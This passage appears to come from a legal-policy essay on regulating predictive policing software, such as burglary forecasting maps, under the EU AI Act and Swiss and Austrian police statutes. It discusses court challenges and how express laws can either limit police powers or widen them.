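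Some of this software isn't AI under the Act. The Act's introductory remarks exclude systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Zurich's definition resembles this passage. A program that draws a circle with a fixed radius around each burglary is such a system. The Commission's guidelines also exclude very simple forecasts, such as those that only use an average of past values. A risk terrain model that learns its weights from data is more likely to be AI, but being AI has few consequences for a model that is neither banned nor high-risk.

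For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, suitable data, logs and human oversight. Police forces also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using such a system. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the third annex, such as those by the police, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

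The AI Act can't replace a national legal basis. It sets requirements for AI systems and prohibits a few uses, but it doesn't give police forces any tasks or powers. The annex covers police systems only in so far as EU or national law permits their use, and the introductory remarks add that classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make it lawful. The Act also doesn't generally authorise the processing of personal data. An Austrian ministry that wants to use a burglary map must still rely on the SPG, including section 58a for the crime records, and can't treat the absence of an EU ban as approval.

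### Whether express laws limit the police or encourage them

Critics have good reason to fear broad statutes. Lucerne's section extended to shoplifting, Zurich's covers every police task, and the Austrian passenger-data act mentions "other" databases without specifying which. Such breadth is sometimes deliberate, as in north-west Switzerland, where the drafters openly wanted to cover software that didn't exist yet.

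Governments also tend to propose several police powers in one bill. The Lucerne bill that introduced the rule on serial crime also provided for automatic number-plate recognition and longer police custody. Zurich's amendment also allows the police to enter closed internet forums with a judge's approval. A member of parliament who wants to legalise only a burglary map may have to accept the other powers or vote against the whole bill.

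A broad law can also make objections harder to sustain. Before Zurich's amendment, the police would have had to explain why their general duties covered a model that uses income. Now they can cite a parliamentary decision on "analysis systems", even if nobody in the debate considered such a model.

People can debate an express law, challenge it in court and repeal it. The Swiss cases support the points about debate and court challenge. Zurich's minority lost its motion but forced the majority to defend the wording in public. Mario Senn of the liberal FDP said that opponents would probably have denied the police cars in the early twentieth century. In *Gegen die Massenüberwachung der Bevölkerung* (2026), the Democratic Lawyers of Zurich list Columberg among those who brought the complaint to the Federal Supreme Court, so a politician who lost the vote could continue the argument there.

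In the Lucerne case, the court annulled the rules on number-plate recognition and on a shared police information network, and it limited the analysis systems to simple ones. The fifteen complainants didn't have to prove that the police had used their data, because Swiss law allows people to challenge a cantonal statute that might affect them. When the Zurich city police started using PRECOBS in 2014, there was no comparable statute to challenge.

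Such challenges are harder elsewhere. In Austria the opposition may be able to challenge a federal statute, but an individual must normally show that it affects her rights directly, which a resident of a flagged street could rarely do. Repeal is possible everywhere, but a majority can also vote to loosen the rules, as happened in San Francisco.

Opponents don't always choose the most democratic route either. In Zurich, 3,000 signatures would have been enough to force a popular vote on the amendment, but Györffy records that nobody demanded one. Opponents may have expected to lose, which would be some evidence of public support for the amendment, or they may have thought that a court was the right place for an argument about rights.

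The reply is strongest where software analyses people. If a statute on such software is too broad, a court can narrow it by applying the right to data protection, as judges did in Luxembourg and Lausanne. A court has much weaker grounds for narrowing a law on forecasts based on anonymous counts, so a badly drafted authorisation would probably remain as broad as parliament made it. For patrol-steering software, one sentence permitting "analysis" could therefore be worse than no new law, because it would give parliament's approval without setting any limits.

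A narrower law could prohibit certain factors, as Györffy's proposal suggests, and require the police to name their programs, as the court demanded in Lucerne. It could also require the police to present evidence first, as in Santa Cruz. Lawmakers could let the permission expire after a few years, so that the police would have to show results to renew it. None of the European laws described here does all of this for forecasts about places.
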